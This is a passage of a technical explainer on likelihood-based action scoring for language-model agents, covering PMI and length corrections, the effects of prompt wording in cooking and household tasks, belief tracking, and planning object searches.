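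Their correction divides the phrase's probability by its probability in a neutral context:

score(aₖ) = P(aₖ | x) / P(aₖ | x₀)

The neutral context x₀ is a short text, usually the last words of the prompt, that sets up the same kind of continuation but leaves out the details of the situation. For an agent, it could be "You should next". The score is how many times more probable the phrase becomes when the prompt includes the situation. Its logarithm is a form of pointwise mutual information, so researchers call the method PMI.

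Here is a constructed example. An agent has brought the shopping home and must put away the milk.

| | "refrigerate the milk" | "drink the milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the situation | 2% | 6% |
| Other wordings of the same action, in the situation | 28% | 1% |
| Probability after the neutral context | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Corrected score | 200 | 30 |

Drinking the milk has three times the raw score of refrigerating it. But across all phrasings, the model gives refrigerating it a probability of 30%, mostly as "put the milk in the fridge", and drinking it only 7%. The correction ranks the actions in the same order as these totals, without needing a list of synonyms, because "refrigerate" is a rare verb and dividing by its low neutral probability offsets its low raw score. If the neutral context is fixed, the program can compute the denominators once and store them.

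The division can also give nonsense a high score. Suppose the list included "uncork the milk", with a probability of 0.001% in the situation and 0.000002% after the neutral context. Its score would be 500, the highest of the three. Requiring a minimum probability in the situation would exclude it. Goel (2023) suggests such a threshold in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*.

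The correction is related to length normalisation. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens may work because length is a rough guide to how improbable a phrase is in general. If each token costs about the same amount c in a neutral context, then log P(aₖ | x₀) is about −cNₖ, and the log of the corrected score becomes

log P(aₖ | x) + cNₖ

This is a fixed bonus for every token. Because it is added to the score, whereas token normalisation divides the score by the number of tokens, it leaves the ratio between two phrases of equal length unchanged, and the tomato would stay ahead of the onion by 7 to 1. The value of c would have to come from trial and error.

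### When the neutral context helps and when it hurts

Holtzman and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions. Their correction gave the best or joint best result on 62% to 87% of the sets, depending on model size. On a set of school science questions, the largest GPT-3 scored 33% with raw probability, 44% with token normalisation and 58% with the correction.

To show that competition was the cause, they reversed a set of questions about cause and effect. Each option became the context, and the model scored the same fixed sentence every time, so different wordings couldn't compete. This improved the accuracy of raw scoring for several smaller models but slightly lowered it for the two largest, which had started at 79% and 85%. They attributed part of this to less natural phrasing. Even so, the evidence that competition is the main cause is weaker for the larger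 models.

The correction did badly where the neutral probability carried useful information. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the sensible continuation of a passage, and many of the wrong answers are odd as pieces of text. Dividing by the neutral probability discards that information, and the largest GPT-3 scored 54% with the correction against 77% with token normalisation. On an easier set of science questions, where the right answer was often a stock phrase, raw probability scored 74% and the correction 63%.

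Goel repeated the comparison on LLaMA-2 7B, the successor to the model in the kitchen experiments:

| Test | Raw probability | Token normalisation | Divided by neutral probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite popular misconceptions | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| COPA, causes and effects | 82% | 69% | 83% |
| StoryCloze, endings of short stories | 77% | 68% | 82% |

Token normalisation gains 20 points on one test and loses 13 on another with the same model. Dividing by the neutral probability seems safer on average, but it can still fail badly. On the misinformation questions in TruthfulQA, accuracy fell from 75% to 8%. The right answer to many of these was "I have no comment", which suits almost any question, so its probability rises little when a particular one is asked.

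An agent's list often contains such actions, for example "wait", "done" or "walk to the kitchen". Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the correction is equivalent to choosing the option that makes the question most probable, so an option that is right for many questions has to divide probability among them. By the same reasoning, an action that is useful in most situations would score too low in each.

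Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out that competition cannot change the top choice if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two candidates. For example, if the best option has 55% and the next has 35%, the remaining 10% could all belong to synonyms of the second option, and it would still lose. The first kitchen decision does not meet this condition, because about 96% of the probability lies outside the list and the tomato leads the bowl by only 0.42 percentage points. Competition could therefore have decided their order, although there is no evidence that it did.

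A program can move probability onto the listed options by printing them in the prompt. On one broad exam, showing the options without the question raised their total probability from almost zero to 67%, averaged over six models. Adding the question then raised the total by only 3 percentage points but accuracy by 12, so a high total does not show that a model chooses well. For base models, which have learned only to predict text, printing the options sometimes lowered accuracy. For the strongest instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, printing the options was essential, and dividing by the neutral probability then generally made them worse. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and the tests were exam questions, where the options change every time. An agent sees much the same list at every step, and Wiegreffe and colleagues left that case for later work.

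### Removing the differences at the source

If the designer knows the main wordings of an action, the program can add up their probabilities. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) defines the probability of an action as the sum over all token sequences that produce the same command. In the milk example, summing gives 30% against 7% with no neutral context. The program has to do this before using the softmax output as a policy, and the designer has to list synonyms about as thoroughly for each action, or the best-described action gains an advantage. Adding the synonyms to the candidate set is not enough, because adding or duplicating a candidate changes the shares of all the others, as *JET* (2026) points out.

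Labelling each candidate with a letter and scoring the letter instead of the phrase removes the effects of length and wording. *Omni-JEV* (2026), a system that makes decisions from text or speech, lists up to five candidate actions as A to E and reads the probabilities of the five letters at a single position. Each letter is one token, so the scores need no correction for length. However, models can assign a higher probability to a letter because of its position. *Omni-JEV* shuffles the candidates during training so that the model doesn't learn to associate a letter with a particular action.

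### Choosing a correction

No correction wins everywhere, so the choice depends on the model and the list:

- With an instruction-tuned model, print the actions with letters, score the letters and apply no correction. Shuffle the order a few times to see whether the choice follows the action or the letter.
- With a base model and phrases of equal length in everyday words, use the raw scores.
- If the lengths differ, use word normalisation, and multiply the divided logs by a typical length if the agent samples. If the longest phrases then come out on top in one state after another, weaken the correction with a γ below 1.
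- If an action has an unusual name, replace it with the most common one or add up several wordings. Divide by the neutral probability only when neither is practical, set a minimum for the probability in the situation, and look closely at general-purpose actions such as "wait".

The option that looks best still needs to be compared with the raw scores on a few dozen states where the right action is known. These should include some states where the right phrase is among the shortest on the list and some where it is among the longest, because a correction that fixes one kind can break the other.

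## Wording the observation, the task and the actions

Wording changes the scores the model produces, often by more than a length correction adjusts them afterwards. Tan and colleagues give four rules for wording. The observation prompt should run grammatically into the action phrase, the phrase should keep its articles, the prompt should name the objects that the agent ought to use, and one action may have different phrases in different situations. They tested little of this advice directly, but much of it can be checked against the token probabilities they print for 33 decisions. All the kitchen and household figures below come from LLaMA-7B, the 2023 model, before further training.

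### Grammar and articles

The probability of a sentence depends partly on how likely anyone is to want to convey its message and partly on whether the wording follows the grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write this as

P(s) = Σₘ Σ_g P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

where s is the string of words, m is a possible message, and g is 1 if the string expresses the message grammatically and 0 if it contains an error. Either part can outweigh the other. "He went to the store herself" is ungrammatical, but a model may still prefer it to "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write about an unnamed "he" far more often than about anyone called Cordelia.

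A phrase's score should reflect what the phrase means, but a grammatical slip lowers the score for a reason unrelated to the action. Every phrase on the list should therefore be equally well formed when it follows the prompt. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that all the models it examined gave grammatical sentences a higher average probability than their ungrammatical counterparts.

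The prompts end in words such as "you should first" so that actions worded like "pick up the tomato" complete the sentence grammatically. The completed sentence also has to make sense. Every kitchen prompt's last sentence begins "To serve the dish", even at the final step of the tomato salad task, when the agent is carrying a bowl of chopped tomato and should serve it. Adding the correct action then makes the sentence circular, in effect "To serve the dish, you should first serve the dish". Without a length correction, that action gets 20.5%, against 58.4% for taking the bowl that the agent already holds. Tan and colleagues attribute the low score to the limited ability of LLaMA-7B. The circular wording probably contributes, and replacing the opening with "To complete the order" would be an easy test.

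Articles matter because the model gives them a high probability. In the twelve kitchen prompts that offer "pick up the tomato", the probability of "the" after "pick up" is between 63% and 82%. If the phrase were "pick up tomato", "tomato" would share the remaining probability with "a", "your" and every other possible next word. Tan and colleagues say the probability of "tomato" then becomes extremely low, but they give no figures for the comparison.

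Adding an article such as "the" also raises a phrase's word-normalised score, because the model finds the extra word easy to predict. Other padding has the same effect. In the Entertainment task, the phrase for the command to sit is "take a seat on the sofa", which has six words. When the sofa is still out of reach, the raw scores correctly favour "move to the sofa" by 60.2% to 24.7%, but word normalisation puts "take a seat on the sofa" ahead by 28.5% to 21.2%. Tan and colleagues again attribute the error to LLaMA-7B, but the model's raw scores ranked the two actions correctly. The alternative phrase "sit on the sofa" would have had four words, the same number as "move to the sofa".

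### Naming objects in the prompt

Language models tend to repeat words that appear in their context. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They gave five models, including the successor to LLaMA-7B, a short context followed by an unrelated question, and measured the probability that the next token would be a word from the context. The context raised this probability in every model, often by a factor of 10 to 100, even when it was a single random word such as "Promotion", so a word does not have to be relevant to the question to have this effect.

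Whole sentences also become more probable when they appear in the prompt. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found this effect in 26 models, and it persisted after instruction tuning. It was generally weaker in larger models but still large. In the Qwen3 family, placing an opinion statement in the prompt raised its average log probability per token by 3.91 in the smallest model and by 3.35 in the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. An increase of 3.35 multiplies the probability of a typical token by about 28. Statements on a similar topic that were not in the prompt also became more probable, and this gain grew with model size. A designer using a larger model should therefore expect related wording to have an influence as well as exact repetition.

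The effect can be strong. In the tomato and lettuce task, "pick up the onion" is a candidate action for seven of the prompts. In the three that mention an onion, the first token of "onion" has a probability between 3.2% and 8.1% after "pick up the". In the four that don't, it has a probability of 0.01%, though the situations also differ in other ways.

For the same reason, the rule can raise the score of the wrong action. An accurate description of the scene must include any onion the agent can see, even though no recipe uses it. When the agent is holding a lettuce and an onion is on the table, the model scores picking up the onion above picking up the tomato, which the prompt mentions only in the task description. To counteract this, Tan and colleagues suggest repeating the names of wanted objects. They also use the task description to name objects that are out of sight, as the next section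 discusses.

The model repeats verbs from the prompt as readily as nouns. When the agent is holding the pancake and the prompt describes the microwave as "opened", "open the microwave" has the highest raw score, 79.1%, while putting the pancake inside has 7.3%. The model does respond to the meaning, since its probability for "open" falls from 59.4% when the microwave is closed to 16.9% when it is open. But "open" is still almost six times as likely as "put", and the word "opened" in the prompt may be part of the reason.

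### One action with several phrases

A programmer can attach a different phrase to the same command whenever the situation changes. The aim is contextual appropriateness, or a natural continuation of the prompt. In the tomato salad, three commands change their phrases in the first few steps:

| Command | New situation | Old and new phrase | First token | Raw share | Word-normalised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
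| Go to the board | The agent has picked up the tomato | "walk to the cutting board" → "put the tomato on the cutting board" | 0.06% → 11.44% | 0.09% → 57.69% | 16.56% → 56.71% |
| Deliver | The agent has picked up the tomato | "serve nothing" → "serve the dish" | 4.65% → 2.98% | 0.01% → 31.29% | 0.19% → 16.90% |
| Chop | The tomato is now on the board | "chop nothing" → "chop the tomato" | 6.24% → 4.55% | 0.00% → 37.91% | 0.05% → 26.27% |

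For the cutting board, the whole gain comes from the verb. "Put" is about 190 times as probable as "walk" was, while the rest of the new phrase is slightly less probable than the rest of the old one (4.4% versus 5.8%). The joint probability rises roughly 145-fold, from 0.0035% to 0.51%, even though the new phrase has three more tokens.

The observation changed along with the wording, so this is not a controlled test of the wording. The agent's hands were empty before and it now holds a tomato, which makes going to the cutting board more sensible under either wording. Some indirect evidence suggests that the wording caused most of the change. In nine kitchen prompts that offer a phrase beginning with "walk", the phrase's probability never exceeds 0.36%, including in one where the agent is holding a chopped tomato. People rarely describe crossing a kitchen as walking. Tan and colleagues could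 have separated the two influences by scoring both phrases in both situations, which takes only two more evaluations.

Tan and colleagues' own example of the rule does less well. When the agent is carrying a bowl, they replace the command to fetch the tomato with a phrase about putting the tomato in it, which they say fits the context better and therefore has a higher probability. In the tomato and lettuce task, "put the tomato in the bowl" gets a raw share of only 0.90% at that point. One cause is its length, as the previous section explained. Another is that "bowl" competes with "tomato" as the noun after "put the". The model gives 59% to the first token of "bowl" there and 1.2% to that of "tomato", since a person holding a bowl is most likely to put down the bowl. "Add the tomato to the bowl" might avoid that competition, but Tan and colleagues report no score for it.

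### The one controlled rewording

Only one of their comparisons holds everything fixed except a few words. At the start of the Entertainment task, the agent is in the kitchen, has empty hands, and can see chips and milk across the room. It should go to the chips, an action phrased as "reach for the chips". One version of the prompt states that the snacks are "not within your immediate reach", and the other that they are "not close to you". The token probabilities of the phrase are:

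| Prompt wording | "reach" | "for" | "the" | "ch" | "ips" | Joint probability | Raw share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not within your immediate reach" | 16.71% | 48.00% | 53.21% | 72.95% | 99.96% | 3.11% | 79.94% |
| "not close to you" | 6.48% | 23.32% | 64.79% | 74.24% | 99.94% | 0.73% | 61.26% |

"Reach" becomes 2.6 times less probable and "for" 2.1 times less. A small rise in the probability of "the" offsets a little of the loss, and the probabilities of the tokens for the chips barely change. The two sentences give the agent the same information, so the difference comes from the word "reach", which is a noun in the prompt and a verb in the action phrase. Contextual entrainment directly explains the drop in "reach", but the drop in "for" needs another explanation. Perhaps the sentence about reach makes "reach" more likely to mean stretching out a hand and less likely to mean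 arriving somewhere.

The fall in the chips phrase's share from 80% to 61% understates the change. Its joint probability falls by a factor of 4.3, but the milk phrase, which also begins with "reach for", loses probability too. The three phrases for leaving the kitchen matter most for behaviour. Their combined share rises from 14% to 34%, so an agent that samples would leave without the snacks more than twice as often. With word normalisation, their combined share rises from 52% to 59%, and the chips phrase's share falls from 31.8% to 26.8%.

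This example covers only one rewording in one state with one old model, so it shows how a synonym can change a policy but not how large such changes usually are.

A word borrowed from the prompt also keeps its effect after the situation has changed. Later in the pancake task, the agent is holding the pancake and should go to the microwave. The prompt says that the microwave is out of reach, and "reach for the pancake" gets 26.8%. The probability of "reach" is 1.31%, the same as when reaching for the pancake was right. Only the noun becomes less likely, with the first token of "pancake" falling from 14.7% to 2.5%.

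### Natural phrases for wrong actions

The phrase for an action can become more appropriate without the action becoming any better, and "serve the dish" is the clearest case. As soon as the agent picks up the whole tomato, the phrase for delivery changes from "serve nothing" to "serve the dish", and its raw share rises from 0.01% to 31.3%. An untrained agent that samples its actions would serve the whole tomato, and incur the penalty, nearly one time in three.

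The probability of the first token, "serve", fell from 4.65% to 2.98%. The score still rose because the programmer replaced "nothing", which the model almost never writes after "serve", with a noun that fits. The change was reasonable, since the agent now holds something it can deliver, but it also gave a natural wording to an action that is valid and yet a mistake.

Tan and colleagues point out that if an agent with raw scores happens to serve the tomato several times during training and is penalised each time, it may learn to avoid the state altogether and stop picking up the tomato. The wording would then have discouraged a correct action one step before the mistake.

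"Chop nothing" has the opposite effect, as the word "nothing" reduces the action's share of the candidate set to 0.00%. With the tomato in hand, the model gives the first token of "chop" 6.24%, twice as much as "serve". If the phrase had been "chop the tomato", and its remaining tokens had been as probable as they are one step later, its joint probability would have been about 3%. Its share would then have been around 77%, far ahead of putting the tomato on the board, even though chopping can't succeed until the tomato is on a board.

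### Whether the knowledge comes from the designer

That estimate suggests that the model would try to chop a tomato that isn't on the board if the wording didn't prevent it. Someone who knows that chopping requires an ingredient on the board wrote "nothing" into the phrase for every other situation. If much of the agent's competence comes from such choices, a good score is weaker evidence of what the language model knows.

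In VirtualHome, the list of action phrases changes with the situation. "Grab the chips" appears only when the chips are near, and "reach for the chips" then disappears. Each printed list has three to seven of the 10 or 17 phrases that exist for the task. When the agent is holding both snacks, all three remaining phrases are for leaving the kitchen, which is what it should do next. The filter is incomplete, since "open the microwave" stays on the list when the microwave is already open, but it removes many mistaken actions before the model scores any.

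The verbs carry information too. Going to a room, to food and to furniture is one command in VirtualHome, and Tan and colleagues gave it three wordings, "walk to", "reach for" and "move to", partly so that the probabilities would differ. At the start of the pancake task, "reach for the pancake" beats "move to the microwave" by about 5 to 1. The first two tokens favour the pancake by 19 to 1, while the remaining tokens favour the microwave by almost 4 to 1. The correct ranking therefore depends on the verbs that the designer assigned. (The nouns would score differently after another verb, so this does not prove that a shared verb would reverse the order.)

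The observation prompts also contain hints. At two steps, the prompt mentions that the object the agent needs next is not close, but omits another object that is also out of reach. After the agent has put the chips on the coffee table, it should go to the television, and the prompt mentions the distance to the television but not to the sofa. Once the television is on, the agent should go to the sofa, and the prompt mentions the distance to the sofa but not to the coffee table. Together with contextual entrainment, this selective wording comes close to naming the answer.

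Tan and colleagues reply that scripts convert the raw observations and actions into prompts, so nobody adjusts the wording by hand during an episode. They also compare their agent with a small network trained from scratch by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update changes the policy. That network receives the same observations as numbers, and in VirtualHome it also received masks that removed unrelated actions. In the kitchen, neither agent had a mask, so Tan and colleagues kept the two "nothing" phrases on the list, although they consider them unnecessary.

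Because scripts write the text, no person was steering the agent. But the scripts still supply knowledge of the task, since a rule that writes "chop nothing" whenever there is nothing on the board to chop encodes a precondition for chopping. This makes the kitchen comparison with PPO less even than it looks. PPO's network has to learn by trial and error that chopping fails with empty hands, while the language model, given that phrase, assigns the action almost no probability from the start.

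The masks are a better answer because they gave the PPO network much the same help as the filtered lists gave the language model. The network learned nothing in either household task until it had masks, when it completed Food Preparation every time but Entertainment in only 33% of test episodes, averaged over three training runs. The trained language model with word normalisation completed both tasks every time. Filtering therefore cannot explain the whole advantage in Entertainment. The choice of verbs and the sentences about distance might still explain some of it, since the network received no equivalent.

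Tan and colleagues do not report two runs that would help to settle the matter. The first would use an agent that picks at random from the same filtered lists. The untrained language model completed Food Preparation in 81% of episodes, but a random agent might also succeed fairly often, since each printed list has at most seven options and the agent has 50 steps. The second would use an agent whose commands each keep one fixed phrase in every situation. The objection is weaker against their comparisons between length corrections, because those agents used the same scripts.

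### Writing prompts and reporting them

Prompts that ask for the same thing in different words can produce very different results when answers are scored by likelihood. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on school science questions with 12 equivalent prompt templates. Under likelihood scoring, the accuracy of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90%. When the model wrote its answer and a second model judged whether it was correct, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the method of evaluation. This is reassuring about what models can answer, but it doesn't help an agent that acts on likelihood scores, because the scores determine its actions.

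Accuracy alone can miss this sensitivity when the top action stays the same. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) argues that a measure of sensitivity should also include how much the log-likelihood of the same response varies between rewordings. In the comparison about the chips, the top action did not change, but the log probability of its phrase fell by about 1.5.

When writing the prompts:

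- Read each phrase aloud after the prompt for every stage of the task, including the last. Look for circular sentences as well as grammatical errors.
- Use the same grammatical form for all phrases, keep the articles, and choose the shortest ordinary wording. Padding distorts a length correction.
- Refer to an object by the same word in the prompt and in the phrase. Then check which unwanted phrases share words with the prompt, especially verbs such as "open" and "reach".
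- Before replacing a phrase, score the old and the new one in both situations. Compare the joint probabilities token by token, because the shares also depend on the rest of the list.
- Describe all objects of the same kind in the same way. If the prompt gives the distance to one piece of furniture, it should give the distance to the others.

When reporting the results:

- Publish the script, every phrase with the condition that triggers it, and the rule that decides which actions are on the list.
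- Include an agent that chooses at random from the same lists and one with a fixed phrase for each command.
- Give any competing method the same filters, and state which hints in the wording it could not receive.
- Test several wordings that contain the same information. Aissi and colleagues did this with four formats, which included a reordered version, one with tags and one in ordinary prose. Report the spread as well as the best result, and repeat the test after training, since an agent trained on one format can do much worse on another.
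- State how many wordings were tried and on which tasks. A prompt refined on the test tasks needs a further test on tasks that its designer had not seen.

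## Choosing an action when needed objects are out of sight

An agent often needs an object that it cannot see. The model can still give a high score to fetching the object if the prompt names it, and in the kitchen experiments the task description names everything the recipe requires. A likelihood score alone does not solve the harder problems of remembering what the agent has already seen and deciding where to look.

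### The task description as a substitute for sight

In the first decision of the tomato salad task, only the task description mentions the bowl, yet "take the bowl" gets a raw share of 44.66%. Tan and colleagues argue that this helps the agent explore during training. Fetching a needed object remains fairly probable even when the object is out of view, while fetching an irrelevant one remains improbable, so an agent that samples its actions tries useful ones more often.

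As evidence, they report that all three trained versions of their agent (with no correction, token normalisation and word normalisation) learned the best policy for both salads in at least two of three training runs. By contrast, they say partial observability left the PPO network stuck on a worse policy. That network still completed both salads in every test episode, so it probably just took more steps than necessary. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the task description, because the language model also had its pretraining and the helpful action phrases. Deleting the bowl from the task description and scoring the phrases again would have tested that effect directly.

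The task description stays the same throughout an episode, so it can't indicate when the agent needs an object. In the first five decisions of the tomato salad, the scene description leaves out the bowl, and the raw share of "take the bowl" is 45%, 8%, 24%, 55% and 55%. The bowl is useful only in the last two of these decisions, after the agent has chopped the tomato. The variation comes from the rest of the prompt and the other candidates, and "take the bowl" is almost as probable at the start as when the agent needs the bowl.

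The kitchen also hides very little. The agent sees just over half the cells from the centre, and each fetching command leads it to the object even when the object is out of view, so it never has to search. VirtualHome hides the other rooms, but the pancake and the microwave are both in the kitchen, where the printed episode begins, and Entertainment requires only one change of room. BabyAI-Text comes closer to requiring a search because objects change position between episodes, but each main training task takes place in a single room, and the agent can find things by turning and taking a few steps. None of these environments requires an agent to choose between a likely but distant hiding place and a less likely one nearby.

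### Objects that the prompt never names

In the tomato and lettuce task, the onion's probability falls sharply when the prompt stops naming it, as the previous section noted. The lettuce is a useful comparison. The agent can see both the lettuce and the onion at the start, but once it has put the tomato on a cutting board, the scene description no longer mentions either. The task description still names the lettuce, so of the two, only the onion disappears from the prompt.

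| Situation | Object | Where the prompt names it | First token after "pick up the" | Raw share of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, hands empty | lettuce | scene and task | 6.10% | 14.88% |
| | onion | scene only | 4.68% | 10.58% |
| Whole tomato on the board | lettuce | task only | 10.77% | 18.61% |
| | onion | nowhere | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Chopped tomato on the board | lettuce | task only | 13.72% | 50.44% |
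| | onion | nowhere | 0.01% | 0.02% |

At first, the two vegetables have similar probabilities. Once both are out of view, the first token of "lettuce" is roughly a thousand times as probable as that of "onion". Both tokens follow the same words in the same prompt, so a difference in the agent's situation cannot explain the gap. The request for a salad of only tomato and lettuce cannot explain it either, because the same request is in the first prompt, where the onion gets 4.68%. In the last situation, the agent needs the lettuce, and fetching it gets the highest share of any action even though the lettuce is out of sight. This is better evidence for the value of the task description than the bowl is.

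The onion's low probability is an advantage here, but it suggests that an object the agent does need would score equally low if neither the scene nor the task named it. Tan and colleagues did not test this, because their task descriptions name every ingredient and the bowl. At a raw share of 0.01%, an agent that samples its actions would need about 7,000 such decisions for a 50% chance of trying the action at least once. Word normalisation raises the onion's share to about 3%, which reduces the number of decisions needed to 23.

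General knowledge might weaken the effect. A request for tea suggests a kettle, so the model may assign the kettle some probability even if the prompt never mentions it. However, onions are common in salads, and that association did not keep the onion's probability high, although the word "only" may have helped lower it.

Carta and colleagues include a task of this kind, where the goal names a locked door but not the key that opens it. Their trained agent had found no reliable strategy for it after 1.5 million steps. This result does not test the inference, because their commands, such as "pick up" and "toggle", contain no nouns, and the agent also had to discover that "toggle" opens doors.

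A designer can add the missing object to the task description, or have a script list the objects the agent has seen and where it last saw them. Such a list also raises the scores of distracting candidates, and a low affordance estimate for objects out of sight can cancel the benefit.

### What the prompt has to carry over time

A list of objects seen earlier is a simple form of memory. The prompt can also include recent observations, the full history, a written summary or a computed belief, and each loses different information.

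Carta and colleagues' prompt includes the last three observations and the last two actions, so an object stays in the prompt for two steps after the agent last sees it. If the agent passes a key and then faces away from it for three steps, the key disappears from the prompt and the agent has to find it again. This window keeps the prompt short and suits a single room, but it would lose most of what an agent learned while searching a house.

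Including the full history avoids this loss, but the model has to process more tokens. If a 50-token prompt grows by 30 tokens at each step, reading it once per step over a 50-step episode takes 39,250 tokens, compared with 2,500 without the history. A key–value cache avoids most of the repeated work as long as the program only adds text at the end. The text may still eventually exceed what the model can read at once, in which case the program has to cut it.

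A full history may also lead the agent to repeat actions. If the history records that the agent opened the left cupboard and found it empty, it contains almost the exact words of the candidate "open the left cupboard". Contextual entrainment could then raise that candidate's score, even though opening the cupboard again would be pointless. This is an inference, since the experiments on entrainment did not use action histories.

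A written summary can explicitly record what the agent has ruled out. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite such a summary at every step for a robot called Spot. The summary lists confirmed objects and places, candidates still to check, candidates ruled out and open questions. Listing the ruled-out candidates is meant to prevent repeated effort.

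Such a list loses degrees of confidence. Take the earlier example of a bowl that is equally likely to be in either of two cupboards, but suppose that the agent overlooks it one time in five. After an unsuccessful look in the left cupboard, the probability that the bowl is there is

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

If the agent then looks in the right cupboard and doesn't find the object there either, both cupboards are again equally likely to hold it, so the agent should start over. If its summary had ruled out both cupboards, the agent would have nowhere to look.

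A computed belief stores these probabilities. Chattopadhayay and Halder run the two-step update outside the language model and show the model only the resulting probabilities, without the history. They tested this on a standard problem with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, -100 for opening the other, and -1 for listening, which indicates the correct side 85% of the time.

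After one report, opening a door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second report agrees with the first, the probability of choosing the safe door rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97, and the expected reward to about +6.7. The agent should therefore listen again before it opens a door.

GPT-4o, shown only the latest report, opened a door immediately in all 40 episodes and was right in 32 (80%). A version that wrote down its belief in words did the same. With the computed probabilities, GPT-4o listened 1.45 times on average and was right in 38 (95%). But when Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the same setup again for 25 episodes, it was right in 21 (84%), so the gain in success is uncertain. The change in behaviour is better supported, since the agent also listened in the second run, 1.28 times on average.

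In a larger task about breaking into a computer network, with 64 possible states, the agent with the written belief had the highest average reward, but the averages varied too much to separate the three agents. Chattopadhayay and Halder had planned to include an agent that reads its growing history but could not afford the run, so their results don't show that a computed belief works better than a full history.

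The method also requires a list of all possible states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probability of each observation. Six objects that could each be in any of 20 places give 64 million states. Tracking each object separately reduces this to six lists of 20 probabilities, but it loses connections such as a cup usually being near its saucer. The belief never includes any object or place the designer left out. If the supplied probabilities are wrong, the belief can be precise but wrong.

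### Why the likeliest place may not be the best place to look first

Even a correct belief does not determine where to look, because places differ in how long they take to check. Suppose an apple is in the fridge with probability 0.6 or in a cabinet with probability 0.4. Checking the fridge takes 5 steps and checking the cabinet takes 1. The average number of steps needed to find the apple is then:

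- Cabinet first: 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.0
- Fridge first: 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.4

The agent should open the cabinet first, although the fridge is more likely to hold the apple. When there are two places to search and each takes a fixed number of steps, the agent should start with the one that has the higher probability of holding the apple per step. Here that is 0.4 for the cabinet and 0.12 for the fridge. The fridge would have to be less than 1.5 steps away for the agent to check it first.

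A likelihood score for "open the fridge" reflects at best how plausible the fridge is as a place for an apple. An agent that takes the top-scoring action would therefore need 5.4 steps on average, while one that samples actions in proportion to 0.6 and 0.4 would need about 4.8. Adding the distances to the prompt could change the scores, but the scoring procedure does not multiply probabilities by distances.

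Paudel, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments*, separate the two jobs. A language model estimates the probability P that each container holds the object, and a planner computes the expected cost of starting with that container:

cost = travel + search + (1 − P) × cost of continuing elsewhere

The robot goes to the container with the lowest expected cost and plans again if the object isn't there. To save time, the planner considers at most eight containers, chosen because they are nearby and likely to hold the object.

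They tested this in 150 simulated homes. The robot knew the floor plan and the position of every container but not the contents, and was scored on the distance it travelled. Planning shortened that distance by up to 11.8% compared with asking the language model directly for the next container, and by up to 39.2% compared with a simple greedy strategy. These are best cases and may come from different models or prompts, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from general knowledge of where people keep things, and a smaller part from weighing distance. The simulation revealed a container's contents as soon as the robot arrived, so the test did not account for differences in the effort of opening or emptying containers.

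A designer could also get P from likelihood scoring, using a sentence such as "the apple is in the fridge" for each container. The designer would need to make the usual corrections for length and wording, and check the scores against homes where the locations are known. After each failed search, the program would remove the searched container and rescale the rest.

The wording of the question about locations also affects how far the robot travels. Once Paudel and colleagues' robot has found an object, it can calculate how far it would have travelled with a different prompt or language model. Using these calculations to choose the next prompt reduced the average distance travelled by 6.5% compared with a standard trial-and-error method.

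*Effective Task Planning with Missing Objects using Learning-Informed Object Search* (2026) treats a whole search as a single "find" action within a larger plan. The action's expected cost comes from the same kind of calculation, so a planner can compare searching for a missing object with its other options.

### How language-model agents search

Without such help, language-model agents can search rigidly. In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini look for objects in a series of homes with different layouts and target locations. Only 21% of its action sequences were distinct, compared with 50% for their own method. They also trained the model on expert searches and tested it in homes with similar layouts but objects in different places. In 84.5% of searches, it visited the rooms in an order it had learned in training. Repetition can be reasonable, since the kitchen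 is a sensible place to start looking for an apple in any home, but an agent should change its route when what it finds contradicts its expectations.

Their method keeps general hypotheses about the home in words, for example that mugs are often near the sink, alongside a probability for each type of location. Before each check, a language model imagines what the agent might see and how the probabilities would change. The program then picks the check with the highest expected information gain:

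gain(a) = H(b) − average of H(b′) over the possible observations

Here b is the current belief, b′ is the belief after check a, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the location is certain. On ALFWorld's household tasks, this method found objects more often than other methods without extra training, and used a fifth to a half as many tokens.

Information gain does not solve the apple problem. Checking either the fridge or the cabinet would show where the apple is, so both have the same gain, 0.97 bits. If a check reliably shows whether the object is there and reveals nothing else about other places, the likeliest place always has the highest or joint highest gain, however far away it is. Information gain adds to plausibility when one observation bears on several places, as when an empty sink makes it less likely that mugs are near it. Bae and colleagues also treat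 each check as a single step, however long the walk, so an agent in a large home would still need to account for travel distance.

Sometimes the agent has to move something before it can see what it needs. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to find a barrel with hazardous contents. Its map showed three candidates. One was not a barrel, and tarpaulins covered the other two, so the robot removed them and read the signs underneath. Over 15 tasks at three real sites, the robot's success rate was within 7 percentage points of an oracle policy's, more than four times that of a language-model planner that received no feedback during the task, and about three times that of methods that first built a detailed map and then queried it. Each task accounts for almost 7 points, so the small gap to the oracle is less certain than the large gaps to the other methods.

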